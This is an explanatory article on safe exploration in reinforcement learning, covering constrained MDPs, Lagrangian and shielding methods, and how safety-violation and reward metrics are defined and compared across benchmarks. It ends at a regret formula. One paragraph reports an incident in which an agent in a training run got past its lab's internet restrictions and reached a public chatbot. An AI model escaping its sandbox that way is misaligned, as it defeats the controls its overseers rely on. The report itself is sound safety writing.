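# Measuring Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Safety Violations and Cumulative Reward Against Unrestricted Baselines

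## What is compared when a safe explorer is set beside an unrestricted one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. This suits problems where judging behaviour is easier than programming it, and it has produced strong Go and StarCraft players as well as robot controllers. But some trials do harm. For example, a robot arm that is learning to reach will eventually hit something.

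Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while limiting safety violations during training. Researchers usually argue for a new method by comparing it with an agent that explores the same task without that limit. They measure how often each agent breaks a safety rule and how much reward it earns.

### A grid with a pit

A robot on a grid of nine squares can illustrate the basic terms. The robot starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and a pit lies between them.

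| top left | top middle | top right |
|---|---|---|
| middle left | centre (slippery) | middle right |
| start | pit | goal |

At each step the robot is in a *state* (here, the square it stands on) and chooses an *action* (up, down, left or right). A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Every move brings a *reward* of −1, and the move that enters the goal brings an extra 10. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends at the goal or in the pit. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action for each state, or more generally the probability of each action. Whenever the robot leaves the centre square, in any direction, it slips into the pit with probability 0.1.

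This kind of set-up is called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a starting state, a reward for each state-action pair, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, add labels to the states so that a designer can mark some of them, such as the pit on the grid, as "unsafe".

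The short route goes up, right into the centre, right again and down into the goal. It earns 6 if the robot doesn't slip and −3 if it does, which makes 5.1 on average. The long route follows the top row, takes six moves and earns 4 every time. An agent that maximises reward will therefore take the short route and fall in one episode out of ten. These falls are not a failure of learning, because a fall only forfeits the 10 for the goal, and a one-in-ten chance of that reduces the average reward by less than two extra moves would.

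### Q-learning and DQN

Tabular Q-learning stores one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of state and action. The number estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move the agent revises one entry, by a rule that Ji and Filieri write as

$$Q_t(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{t-1}(s,a) + \alpha\left(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{t-1}(s',a')\right)$$

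Here $s'$ is the state the agent reaches. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the new experience changes the old estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the robot moves right from the centre without slipping. If the old entry for that move is 2 and the best entry for the square it reaches is 8, the new entry is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1 + 0.9 \times 8) = 4.1$. In the next episode the robot makes the same move, but slips and falls. The fall ends the episode, so there is no future reward to add, and the entry drops to $0.5 \times 4.1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 1.55$, which reflects the danger only because the robot fell.

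An agent that always took the action that looked best might never discover a better one. Q-learning agents therefore usually follow the *epsilon-greedy* rule, taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, the agent picks each action at random 2.5% of the time. One of the four actions at the start leads straight into the pit, so even a robot with a perfect table would walk into it on about one in forty visits to the start. Ji and Filieri note that, in a finite problem, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, and these pairs include moving right from the start, into the pit.

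A table is no use when the state is continuous, such as a robot's exact position and speed, because the agent may never see the same state twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network whose weights are $\theta$. At iteration $i$, training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and a target:

$$L_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y_i - Q(s,a;\theta_i))^2\right], \qquad y_i = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_{i-1})\right]$$

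The target is the same as in Q-learning, but it is computed with the previous iteration's weights so that it stays fixed while the current weights change. An update now also changes the estimates for states the agent has never visited, which can make them more or less accurate. Exploration is still epsilon-greedy.

Both learners have to find the best action in a finite list, so researchers need other unrestricted baselines for robots with continuous controls. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) used TRPO and PPO, two methods that adjust the policy directly, and gave them a reward that contained no information about safety.

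### Giving safety its own number

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c_t$ at each step, separate from the reward $r_t$, and a budget $d$ that the designer chooses. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

With several kinds of danger there can be several costs, each with its own budget.

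Let a fall on the grid cost 1 and everything else 0, and set $d = 0.05$, or one fall in twenty episodes on average. The short route has an expected cost of 0.1 and is now out of bounds. The long route is allowed and earns 4. Slightly better is to toss a coin at the middle-left square and take each route half the time, which uses up the budget exactly and earns 4.55. (Without the constraint, a policy never needs to randomise in order to be optimal.)

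The budget limits average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have a few episodes with very high cost. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants from earlier work: a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, a cap on the expected cost of the worst fraction of outcomes, and a separate cap for each state. Ji and Filieri require that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state not exceed a threshold. On the grid, an episode contains at most one fall, so a policy's expected cost equals its probability of falling.

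If a designer tries to enforce safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each fall, the right penalty is hard to choose. In the grid, a penalty of $p$ gives the short route an average reward of $5.1 - 0.1p$, which drops below 4 once $p$ passes 11. A penalty of 10 therefore leaves the robot on the short route, and a penalty of 12 sends it round by the top. The threshold of 11 cannot be derived from the phrase "one fall in twenty" alone, and in a realistic task nobody can calculate the threshold beforehand. Ray and colleagues make the general objection that no formula a designer could check in advance turns a safety specification into the right penalty. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. They add that even a well-chosen fixed penalty shapes only the policy at the end of learning and ignores any requirement to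 stay safe during learning.

Critics of constraints also point out that someone still has to write the cost function. A designer who can get a reward wrong can get a cost wrong, so the constraint may only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs as well. They also expect a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over between tasks far better than a reward would. This is a reasonable defence of the formalism, though they offer parts of it as conjecture. It does not help with measurement, because a count of violations still includes only the events that somebody declared unsafe.

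Some rival definitions of safety need no cost function. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) treat an agent as safe if it can get back to any state it has visited, so that every mistake is reversible. Ray and colleagues object that this rules out irreversible good actions along with the bad ones. On the grid, this definition would rule out reaching the goal.

### Ways of restraining an explorer

The *Lagrangian method* enforces a cost budget with a penalty that adjusts itself. Write $f(\theta)$ for the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $g(\theta)$ for its expected cost minus the budget. The method looks for

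$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ f(\theta) - \lambda\, g(\theta)$$

by moving $\theta$ to raise the expression and $\lambda$ to lower it. While the agent overspends, $g$ is positive and $\lambda$ climbs; while the agent is under budget, $\lambda$ sinks. On the grid it would settle around 11, the number a designer could not have guessed. If $\lambda$ starts low, however, it gets there only because the robot keeps falling. A related method, Constrained Policy Optimization, calculates the penalty coefficient afresh at every update.

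A *shield* sits between the agent and the environment, checks each action the agent proposes, and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. On the grid it would block "right" at the start and, under a strict setting, any step into the centre. Its knowledge of the danger may come from a model, hand-written rules or a person. If that knowledge is correct, the shield can prevent every violation from the first episode on, but errors in it will make the shield block harmless moves or let harmful ones through. Ray and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2017), who used human interventions to override unsafe actions, and Dalal and colleagues (2018), who projected the agent's action onto the closest one predicted to be safe.

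Another family of methods trains a *predictor of danger* on the agent's own history. The predictor estimates how likely a state is to lead to disaster, and the agent treats a high estimate as a penalty or a warning. Lipton and colleagues (2016) named their version "intrinsic fear". The predictor needs some real disasters to learn from, unless someone supplies examples from elsewhere. Ji and Filieri's method also needs them, because its agent discovers unsafe states only by visiting them. Their program uses the recorded episodes to build small simulations of how the agent gets into trouble, and the agent practises in these between periods in the actual environment. The aim is for most accidents to happen in simulation, with only a few of each kind in the actual environment.

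The designer may also have a *known safe policy*, reliable but not efficient, which takes over when the agent gets too close to danger. For the grid, it could be "return to the left-hand column and go round by the top". It has to take over before the robot reaches the centre square, because every way out of that square carries the same risk of slipping, and no fallback can reduce it.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

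The budget in a constrained Markov decision process applies to a single policy, but a learning agent goes through a long series of policies, most of them bad. Ray and colleagues state that the framework alone does not provide a way to achieve or evaluate safe exploration.

Safety violations during training matter in themselves only when training touches the real world. Suppose one learner falls 400 times in its first thousand episodes and then never again, while another falls only 20 times in training but ends with a policy that still falls in one episode out of twenty. If both trained in a simulator, the first is clearly better, because its 400 falls used only a little electricity and its finished policy no longer falls. If every fall wrecks a machine, the second may be the only one anybody can afford to train. Ray and colleagues accept that unsafe trials in a simulator are usually no concern.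 They worked on the problem because they expected training to move out of simulators, especially for systems that deal with people, whose behaviour is hard to simulate.

An agent in training can also reach the real world by accident. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI has since concluded, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it should train its frontier models without any live internet access.

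### The state of measurement in 2019

When Ray and colleagues surveyed the field, they found no agreed way to compare methods of safe exploration. Achiam and colleagues (2017) and Chow and colleagues (2018, 2019) had plotted expected cost against training time and compared the curves by eye, preferring methods whose curves seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes above the budget. Saunders and colleagues, Pham and colleagues (2018) and Dalal and colleagues had counted the times the agent entered an undesired state throughout training. The test problems also differed from paper to paper. The best-known set of small safety problems, the AI Safety Gridworlds of Leike and colleagues (2017), had only one environment meant for safe exploration.

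Judging curves by eye is a weak method because two readers can disagree about which of two jagged lines fluctuates less, and neither can say how large the difference is. A count at least gives a figure others can check, and Ray and colleagues agreed with the papers that used counts.

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. It has 18 environments for measuring constrained learning and 9 without hazards for checking whether an agent can do the task. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path. Each environment returns the cost separately from the reward.

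Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's task performance, whether that policy stays within the cost limit, and the cost incurred throughout training. For the third, they proposed the cost rate, which is total cost divided by total environment steps. They wanted it to cover everything the agent went through in training. Separate test episodes would leave out the falls that happened while the agent was learning.

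## How is a safety violation counted?

The cost rate that Ray and colleagues proposed is one of about ten measures of unsafe behaviour in use, and the choice of measure can change which of two agents ranks as safer. All of the measures depend on what the designer counts as a violation. In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 on each step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A robot that stands in a hazard zone for ten steps incurs a cost of 10, while one that breaks two rules on the same step incurs a cost of 1. At the first difficulty level of the goal-reaching task, the robot can hit a vase without incurring a cost, but at the second level, hitting a vase incurs a cost of 1.

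### Counts and rates

The plainest measure is the total count over training,

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $c_t$ is 1 on an unsafe step. Somebody who has to pay for every broken robot wants exactly this number. It is a poor way to compare agents unless both trained for the same time, because fifty falls in a hundred episodes and fifty falls in a hundred thousand give the same $N$.

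The violation rate per episode is $F/E$, where $F$ is the number of episodes with at least one violation and $E$ is the total number of episodes. The safety rate is $1 - F/E$. Both rates ignore any violations after the first in an episode, so an episode with one unsafe step and an episode with five hundred each add 1 to $F$. The number of violations per step, $N/T$, reflects that difference, but the safe steps in long episodes lower it.

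Suppose agent A runs 100 episodes averaging 200 steps and fails once in 50 of them, while agent B runs 100 episodes averaging 50 steps and fails once in 30 of them. B is safer per episode, with a failure rate of 30% against A's 50%. But A is safer per step, because it failed 50 times in 20,000 steps, or 2.5 times per thousand, while B failed 30 times in 5,000 steps, or 6 times per thousand.

Whether to compare violations per episode or per step depends on what will stay fixed once the agent is in use. If the robot delivers parcels and each delivery is an episode, failures per delivery matter, and B is the better choice. If it patrols a building round the clock, the number of steps per day is fixed, and A is better. It also matters whether B's episodes are short because it finishes sooner or, if a failure ends the episode, because it fails sooner.

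An agent can lower its violation rate per step by wasting time, without becoming any safer. On the grid, the short route takes 3.9 moves on average and the robot falls in one episode out of ten, which is about 26 falls per thousand moves. If the robot first wanders up and down the left-hand column for thirty moves, it still falls in one episode out of ten, but the rate drops to about 3 falls per thousand moves.

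### The argument for cost rate

The cost rate is

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

where $c_t$ may now be any non-negative number. Where costs are 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym, it equals the rate per step. Ray and colleagues called their choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defended it at some length.

They first argue that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They admit that these comparisons have limits, because a much longer run can average away the harm it did early on. If an agent incurs a cost of 10,000 in its first million steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.01 after a million steps to 0.001 after ten million, even though its total cost is still 10,000.

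The cost rate also has a simple relation to the budget. If episodes last $T_{ep}$ steps on average, the average training episode stayed within the budget $d$ exactly when

$$\rho_c\, T_{ep} \le d$$

With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate must not exceed 0.025.

Ray and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the measure should include all costs, rather than only those above the budget, because equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. This is in tension with their defense of constraints elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. If a robot bumps into people, counting every cost seems right, since the twentieth bump hurts as much as the thirtieth, and the budget is only a compromise between safety and the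 task. But if a motor is damaged only above a certain temperature, costs below the budget do no harm and a measure of harm should leave them out. The choice between cost rate and excess cost therefore depends on what the cost stands for.

Ray and colleagues concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a run with a constant cost, even though the unstable run is clearly worse.

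### How violations cancel

To illustrate that weakness, suppose the budget is 25. One run has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another alternates between 0 and 50. If their episodes are equally long, the two runs have the same cost rate.

Subtracting the budget first does not help. Write $C_k$ for the cost of episode $k$ and $K$ for the number of episodes. The signed excess per episode is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - d)$$

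and it is zero for both runs, because every episode 25 under the budget offsets an episode 25 over it. The positive excess leaves no room for that:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(C_k - d,\,0)$$

It is 0 for the steady run and 12.5 for the swinging one.

Chance complicates the positive excess, because the budget limits only the *expected* cost. On the grid, the robot that tosses a coin between the two routes meets its budget of 0.05 exactly, but it falls in one episode out of twenty, and that episode has an excess of 0.95. Scoring each episode separately therefore gives the robot's policy an average positive excess of 0.0475 per episode, even though it meets its constraint. The run that alternates between 0 and 50 is ambiguous for the same reason. If one unchanging policy produces both results by chance, it may be within its budget, but if training alternates between a cautious policy and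 a reckless one, half of the policies break the constraint.

To reduce the effect of chance, researchers average the cost over a batch of episodes before comparing it with the budget. With a small batch, a policy that meets the budget in expectation can still appear to violate it. A large batch can include episodes from different policies, and real differences in their costs can cancel out in the average. Even with a sensible batch size, a policy whose expected cost equals the budget will have a measured average above it about half the time.

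### Violation sums in theory

The Lagrangian method has a built-in link to the signed sum. After each round it changes the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ by a small step $\alpha$ times the signed excess, so that after $K$ rounds

$$\lambda_K = \lambda_0 + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - d)$$

apart from a rule that keeps $\lambda$ from going below zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe this as a pure integral controller, meaning one that responds only to the accumulated error. Such a controller reacts late. When the cost has just come back down to the budget, $\lambda$ is at its highest and goes on pushing the cost down, and it shrinks only after a spell under budget. By then the agent may be too cautious, and as $\lambda$ sinks the cost climbs again.

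The formula also helps explain why guarantees about the signed sum are easier to get. If $\lambda$ provably stays below a ceiling $C$, the signed sum of violations cannot exceed $(C - \lambda_0)/\alpha$. The floor at zero doesn't invalidate this bound, because it can only make $\lambda$ larger than the formula gives. But a ceiling on $\lambda$ limits only the running total. For example, one episode at 50 followed by one at 0 leaves $\lambda$ where it started.

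In a definition, everything turns on whether the brackets that discard negative numbers stand outside the sum or inside it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, put them outside:

$$\text{Violation}(K) = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(b - V_g^{\pi_k}\right)\right)_+$$

Here $V_g^{\pi_k}$ is the expected utility of the policy in round $k$, which must be at least $b$. This is a cost constraint with the sign reversed. The subscript plus replaces a negative total with zero. Because this happens only after the summing, a surplus in one round offsets a shortfall in another.

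Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, discard the negative part first:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(\hat{C}(t) - d,\,0\right)dt$$

$\hat{C}(t)$ is the episode cost of the policy after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. For the run that alternates between 0 and 50, it is 0.5 if each episode's cost is representative of the policy at that moment. The first kind of sum would be 0 for the same run.

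Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their violation sum over $K$ rounds grows no faster than $K^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average violation per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as $K^{-1/4}$, so halving the guaranteed average takes sixteen times as many rounds. They also cite earlier work on an easier case, in which the learner knows beforehand which features of the states matter. The bound there is $K^{1/2}$, so halving the guaranteed average takes only four times as many rounds.

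A sublinear bound therefore guarantees that, in the long run, the average policy comes arbitrarily close to satisfying the constraint. It does not guarantee that the total violation stays finite or that any particular round is safe. The bound can also be loose. The factor in front of $K^{3/4}$ is $d^2H^3|\mathcal{A}|^{3/2}/\gamma$, where $d$ is now the number of features rather than the budget, $H$ is the length of an episode, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. With five features, ten steps, four actions and a margin of 1, and ignoring the hidden constants, the bound drops below the worst possible result, a total failure in every round, only after about $10^{17}$ rounds. The bound is not a forecast, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it is the best attainable.

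Their accounting has another gap, which they acknowledge. In each round, the agent runs its current policy once, and the violation sum includes this run. The sum leaves out the runs that gather data for learning the features. Twice for every step of the episode, the agent follows the previous policy up to that step and then takes a random action. With ten steps per episode, that makes twenty uncounted runs for every counted one. Leaving them out is fine for a simulator. On the grid, a random action at the start sends the robot into the pit one time in four.

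### How often, how far and for how long

A positive excess of 12.5 per episode might come from many small overshoots or from a few huge ones. Two further measures separate the cases. The *violation frequency* is the share of episodes, or of training periods, with a cost above the budget. The *violation magnitude*, in its most useful form, is the average excess over those periods alone:

$$f = \frac{\#\{k : C_k > d\}}{K}, \qquad m = \frac{\sum_k \max(C_k - d,\,0)}{\#\{k : C_k > d\}}$$

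Multiplying $f$ by $m$ gives the positive excess. Neither $f$ nor $m$ depends on the order of events, so researchers may also report the *time to recover*, the number of periods from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the budget.

A third run has a cost of 100 in each of the first 25 episodes and zero after that. Like the two runs above, it has 100 episodes of 1,000 steps.

| | Steady | Swinging | Bad start |
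|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 25 | 0 and 50 in turn | 100 for 25 episodes, then 0 |
| Total cost | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Signed excess per episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive excess per episode | 0 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| Violation frequency | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Frequency after episode 30 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Violation magnitude | none | 25 | 75 |
| Time to recover (episodes) | none | 1 | 25 |
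| Average of the worst tenth | 25 | 50 | 100 |

The swinging run violates the limit more often than the run with the bad start, but does better on every other measure that separates them. Excluding the first thirty episodes removes that advantage, because the run with the bad start has no violations after them.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) presents a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the policy is over its budget, and whose strength depends on how sharply the cost responds to a change in the policy. It measures violation frequency only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the first three million of each run's ten million steps. This suits the paper's question of how steadily a method keeps to its budget once it has learned something. But it is the wrong window for measuring safe exploration, because an agent knows least about what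 is dangerous at the start of training.

They ran every method with five seeds on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. On PointGoal, where a simple robot has to reach a goal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs (of 20,000 steps each) to recover, against 7.1 for PPO-Lag, the ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO. It also had fewer violations, 66 against 112. On PointButton, where the robot presses buttons, CSPO again recovered faster, in 3.7 epochs against 5.1, but it went over the budget more often, with 104 violations against 83. Part of this may be noise, since CSPO finished PointButton with an average cost of 24.4, close enough to the budget of 25 that small random variation could push it over.

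The average time to recover can also improve because a method gets worse. Suppose a run exceeds its budget once, for 20 epochs, so its average time to recover is 20 epochs. If it also has nine one-epoch violations, the average drops to 2.9 epochs. The average therefore means little without the number of violations, which Belouadah and colleagues also report.

Zhang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering. Their method estimates whatever is pushing the cost away from its target and compensates for it without waiting for the error to accumulate. They report reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the magnitude of violations and 67% in the average cost.

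"Up to" means that these are the largest reported cuts, and the three need not come from the same task. If the first two do, and the magnitude is an average over violating periods only, the positive excess fell by 97%, since 0.26 times 0.11 is about 0.03. If the magnitude is an average over all of training, it already includes the frequency, and the fall is 89%. Combining such percentages therefore requires knowing which average they describe.

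The ADRC method also allows costs above the budget at first. Its target starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to $d$, because Zhang and colleagues found that enforcing the final budget at once produced sharp spikes. By their formula, an agent that starts with a steady cost of 100 under a budget of 25 has a target of about 80 after one unit of the method's time scale and about 40 after three. A measure that starts at the first step counts this allowance as violation, while one that starts after 30% of training may miss all of it. If enforcing the final budget at once really does cause a series of spikes, the allowance could still reduce total harm, and the positive excess over the whole run would show this.

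### Tail averages and unbroken runs

An average says little about the worst episodes. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average over a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the worst outcomes. For a cost $Z$ with cumulative distribution $F$ it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \ge F^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right]$$

If one policy incurs a cost of 5 in every episode and another incurs 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 50 in the tenth, both average 5, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 5 for the first and 50 for the second. Estimating this average takes more data because it uses only a tenth of the episodes. The measure also still reduces each episode to a single total cost.

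Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the cost rate doesn't distinguish one long stay in danger within an episode from several brief ones if the total cost is the same. They illustrate this with two paths around a forbidden zone. The total costs are similar, but the longest unbroken stay in the zone is eight steps on one path and three on the other. They consider the second path less harmful and more useful for learning, because brief entries show the agent where the zone's edge is.

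Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode $\tau$ they take the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $m_\tau$, and divide it by the length of the episode, $l_\tau$. They keep the highest value in each batch $D$ of episodes that the agent collects between updates, and then average over batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_{\tau \in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

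An episode of 50 steps with ten unsafe steps in a row scores 0.2. If the same ten steps come in five separate pairs, it scores 0.04. Eckel and colleagues compute the measure separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour later cannot hide a bad start. In their experiments, they average only the worst tenth of the batches.

They tested it on Circle2D, a small task they designed. The reward rises as the agent nears the centre of a circular forbidden zone, so the best point is always off limits. The agent starts on the right, and the best permitted spot is in a corridor on the left. Each step in the zone adds a cost of 1, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the cost budget is 5. At the hardest level, notches in the zone's edge create second-best spots where the agent can get stuck. Five algorithms each trained for a million steps with three seeds. The table gives results for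 three of them at the hardest level. CPO is Constrained Policy Optimization, WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes, and TRPO-Lag is TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty.

| Circle2D, hardest level | CPO | WCSAC | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
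| Final cost (budget 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but in the last third of training the longest stays in the zone took up half the episode for WCSAC and a fifth of it for CPO. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. The experiment supports their claim that algorithms with equal cost rates can behave very differently. But CPO's finished policy exceeds the budget and WCSAC's hardly ever enters the zone, so anyone choosing a policy to use would choose WCSAC's.

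The third column shows a bigger problem with EMCC. TRPO-Lag has the lowest EMCC values of the three but the highest cost rate, because it learned to drive straight through the zone. It spends about nine steps there in every episode, and nine out of fifty is 0.18, close to the 0.19 in the table. A policy that breaks the rule in every episode therefore scores better than one that breaks it rarely but for longer each time. Eckel and colleagues noticed this and advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve, where such a policy shows a steady cost above the budget.

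Batch size also affects the score. CPO and TRPO-Lag collected ten episodes per batch in Circle2D, and WCSAC collected one. The highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value, so the calculation puts CPO at a disadvantage, which makes its lower score more convincing. In another example, the Safety-Gymnasium task SafetyPointCircle1, batch size may instead exaggerate the difference between methods. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method that collects one episode at a time, had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the middle third (0.26 against 0.77). TRPO-Lag collected twenty episodes per batch, so some of that EMCC gap may reflect batch size. Some may also be due to chance, since there were only three seeds.

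Unsafe steps in a row are worse than the same number scattered if the harm builds up, as with overheating. But if each unsafe step is a collision with a different person, ten scattered collisions are as bad as ten in a row.

Dividing by episode length helps when a failure can end the episode early. This can happen in SafetyHopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot has to move without exceeding a speed limit. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, which uses a barrier function to keep the agent within its cost budget. But TRPO-Lag's episodes were much shorter, so it had less time to incur cost. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. Eckel and colleagues call that difference substantial, which seems strong for a gap of 0.09 over three seeds, but the direction fits their argument that a low cost per episode can come from episodes that end too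 soon.

### Overshoot during training in CRAX

CRAX applies a non-cancelling measure on a larger scale. It runs both the physics simulation and the learning on a graphics processor, and its peak speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on shared tasks. Tomilin and colleagues say their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one processor, compared with close to a year using the older benchmark. CRAX has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with robots ranging from a simple sphere to a humanoid. The robots have to avoid hazards, keep to a speed limit, crouch under a low ceiling or walk with some of their feet off the ground.

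In the Walker Pathway task, the cost of entering a hazard is graded instead of 0 or 1. It grows with how far in the agent goes, so grazing the edge incurs a lower cost than landing in the middle. In other tasks, any unsafe contact incurs a fixed cost. The budget is 25 in every task, but the number of unsafe steps it allows varies. CumViol divides the overshoot by the budget, which puts all tasks on one scale, but a unit of cost is still not equally serious in each.

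Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods with unrestricted PPO. They ran each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps per run, and chose ten after checking how much additional seeds narrowed the uncertainty. They computed CumViol at the easiest level for four of the safe methods. PPOLag is PPO with the usual Lagrangian penalty. PPOPID also updates $\lambda$ using the present error and its rate of change, which should damp the swings. P3O raises a penalty when the policy breaks the constraint. FOCOPS limits how far each update may move the policy while bounding the expected cost.

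PPOLag and PPOPID differed only slightly at the end of training, but during training PPOPID had less overshoot on every task where either went over the budget. Its designers intended this, and a table of final results would hardly have shown it. P3O had the most overshoot of the four on every task except Point Circle, where the robot has to orbit inside a boundary. On Humanoid Velocity, which has the speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the whole budget, so a typical policy during training had a cost above 50.

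Humanoid Velocity also shows that a final check can completely miss earlier violations. All four methods finished within the budget, but all except FOCOPS, which barely learned the task, had exceeded it earlier. On Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, no method ever exceeded the budget. A CumViol of zero is no achievement on these two tasks because the limit does not bind, and even unrestricted PPO finished within it.

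The measure has two limits that matter for safe exploration. First, $\hat{C}(t)$ is the policy's cost when evaluated at points during training, whereas Ray and colleagues asked for a measure based on everything the agent experienced. If a policy takes more risks while exploring than under evaluation, CumViol will be too low. Second, CumViol ignores every cost below the budget. If each unit of cost is an injury, a run with 24 injuries in each episode scores zero, the same as a run with none.

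## Which reward should be reported beside the violations?

Papers on safe exploration usually report "cumulative reward" next to the violations, and the phrase can mean at least four things. The *episode reward* $R_k$ is the sum of the rewards in episode $k$. The *training reward* is the sum of $R_k$ over all training episodes. A *rolling average* is the mean of $R_k$ over recent episodes, say the last 100. The *final return* is the trained policy's average reward per episode, which researchers usually estimate by running the policy in new episodes with random exploration switched off.

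These figures can rank two learners differently. On the nine-square grid, suppose a cautious robot knows the long route from the start and never leaves it, so it earns 4 in every episode. An unrestricted robot averages −2 for 500 episodes while it wanders and falls, then always takes the short route and averages 5.1. After 1,000 episodes the cautious robot has the higher total training reward, 4,000 against 1,550, but the lower final return. Its rolling average over 100 episodes is higher than the unrestricted robot's until about episode 585. The unrestricted robot's training total would overtake the cautious robot's only after about 3,200 episodes, so which robot has the higher training reward depends on when the experiment stops.

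If the robot does useful work while it learns, the training reward matters. If it learns in a simulator, only the final return does.

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2015) describe a well-known case in which an agent has to walk from one end of a cliff to the other. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, because its update assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step. But during training the agent still takes random steps, and some of them take it over the edge. Sarsa, a variant whose update uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer path further from the edge but earns more reward per episode during training.

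Discounting can also change the reported figure. An agent that earns 1 on each of 1,000 steps has an episode reward of 1,000, but its discounted return is only about 100 if the discount factor is 0.99. A paper that reports "return" should state whether it is discounted.

### Regret and its reference policy

Regret expresses reward as a shortfall. If $V^{\pi_k}$ is the expected reward of the policy in episode $k$, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of a chosen reference policy, the regret after $K$ episodes is

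$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\text{ref}} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

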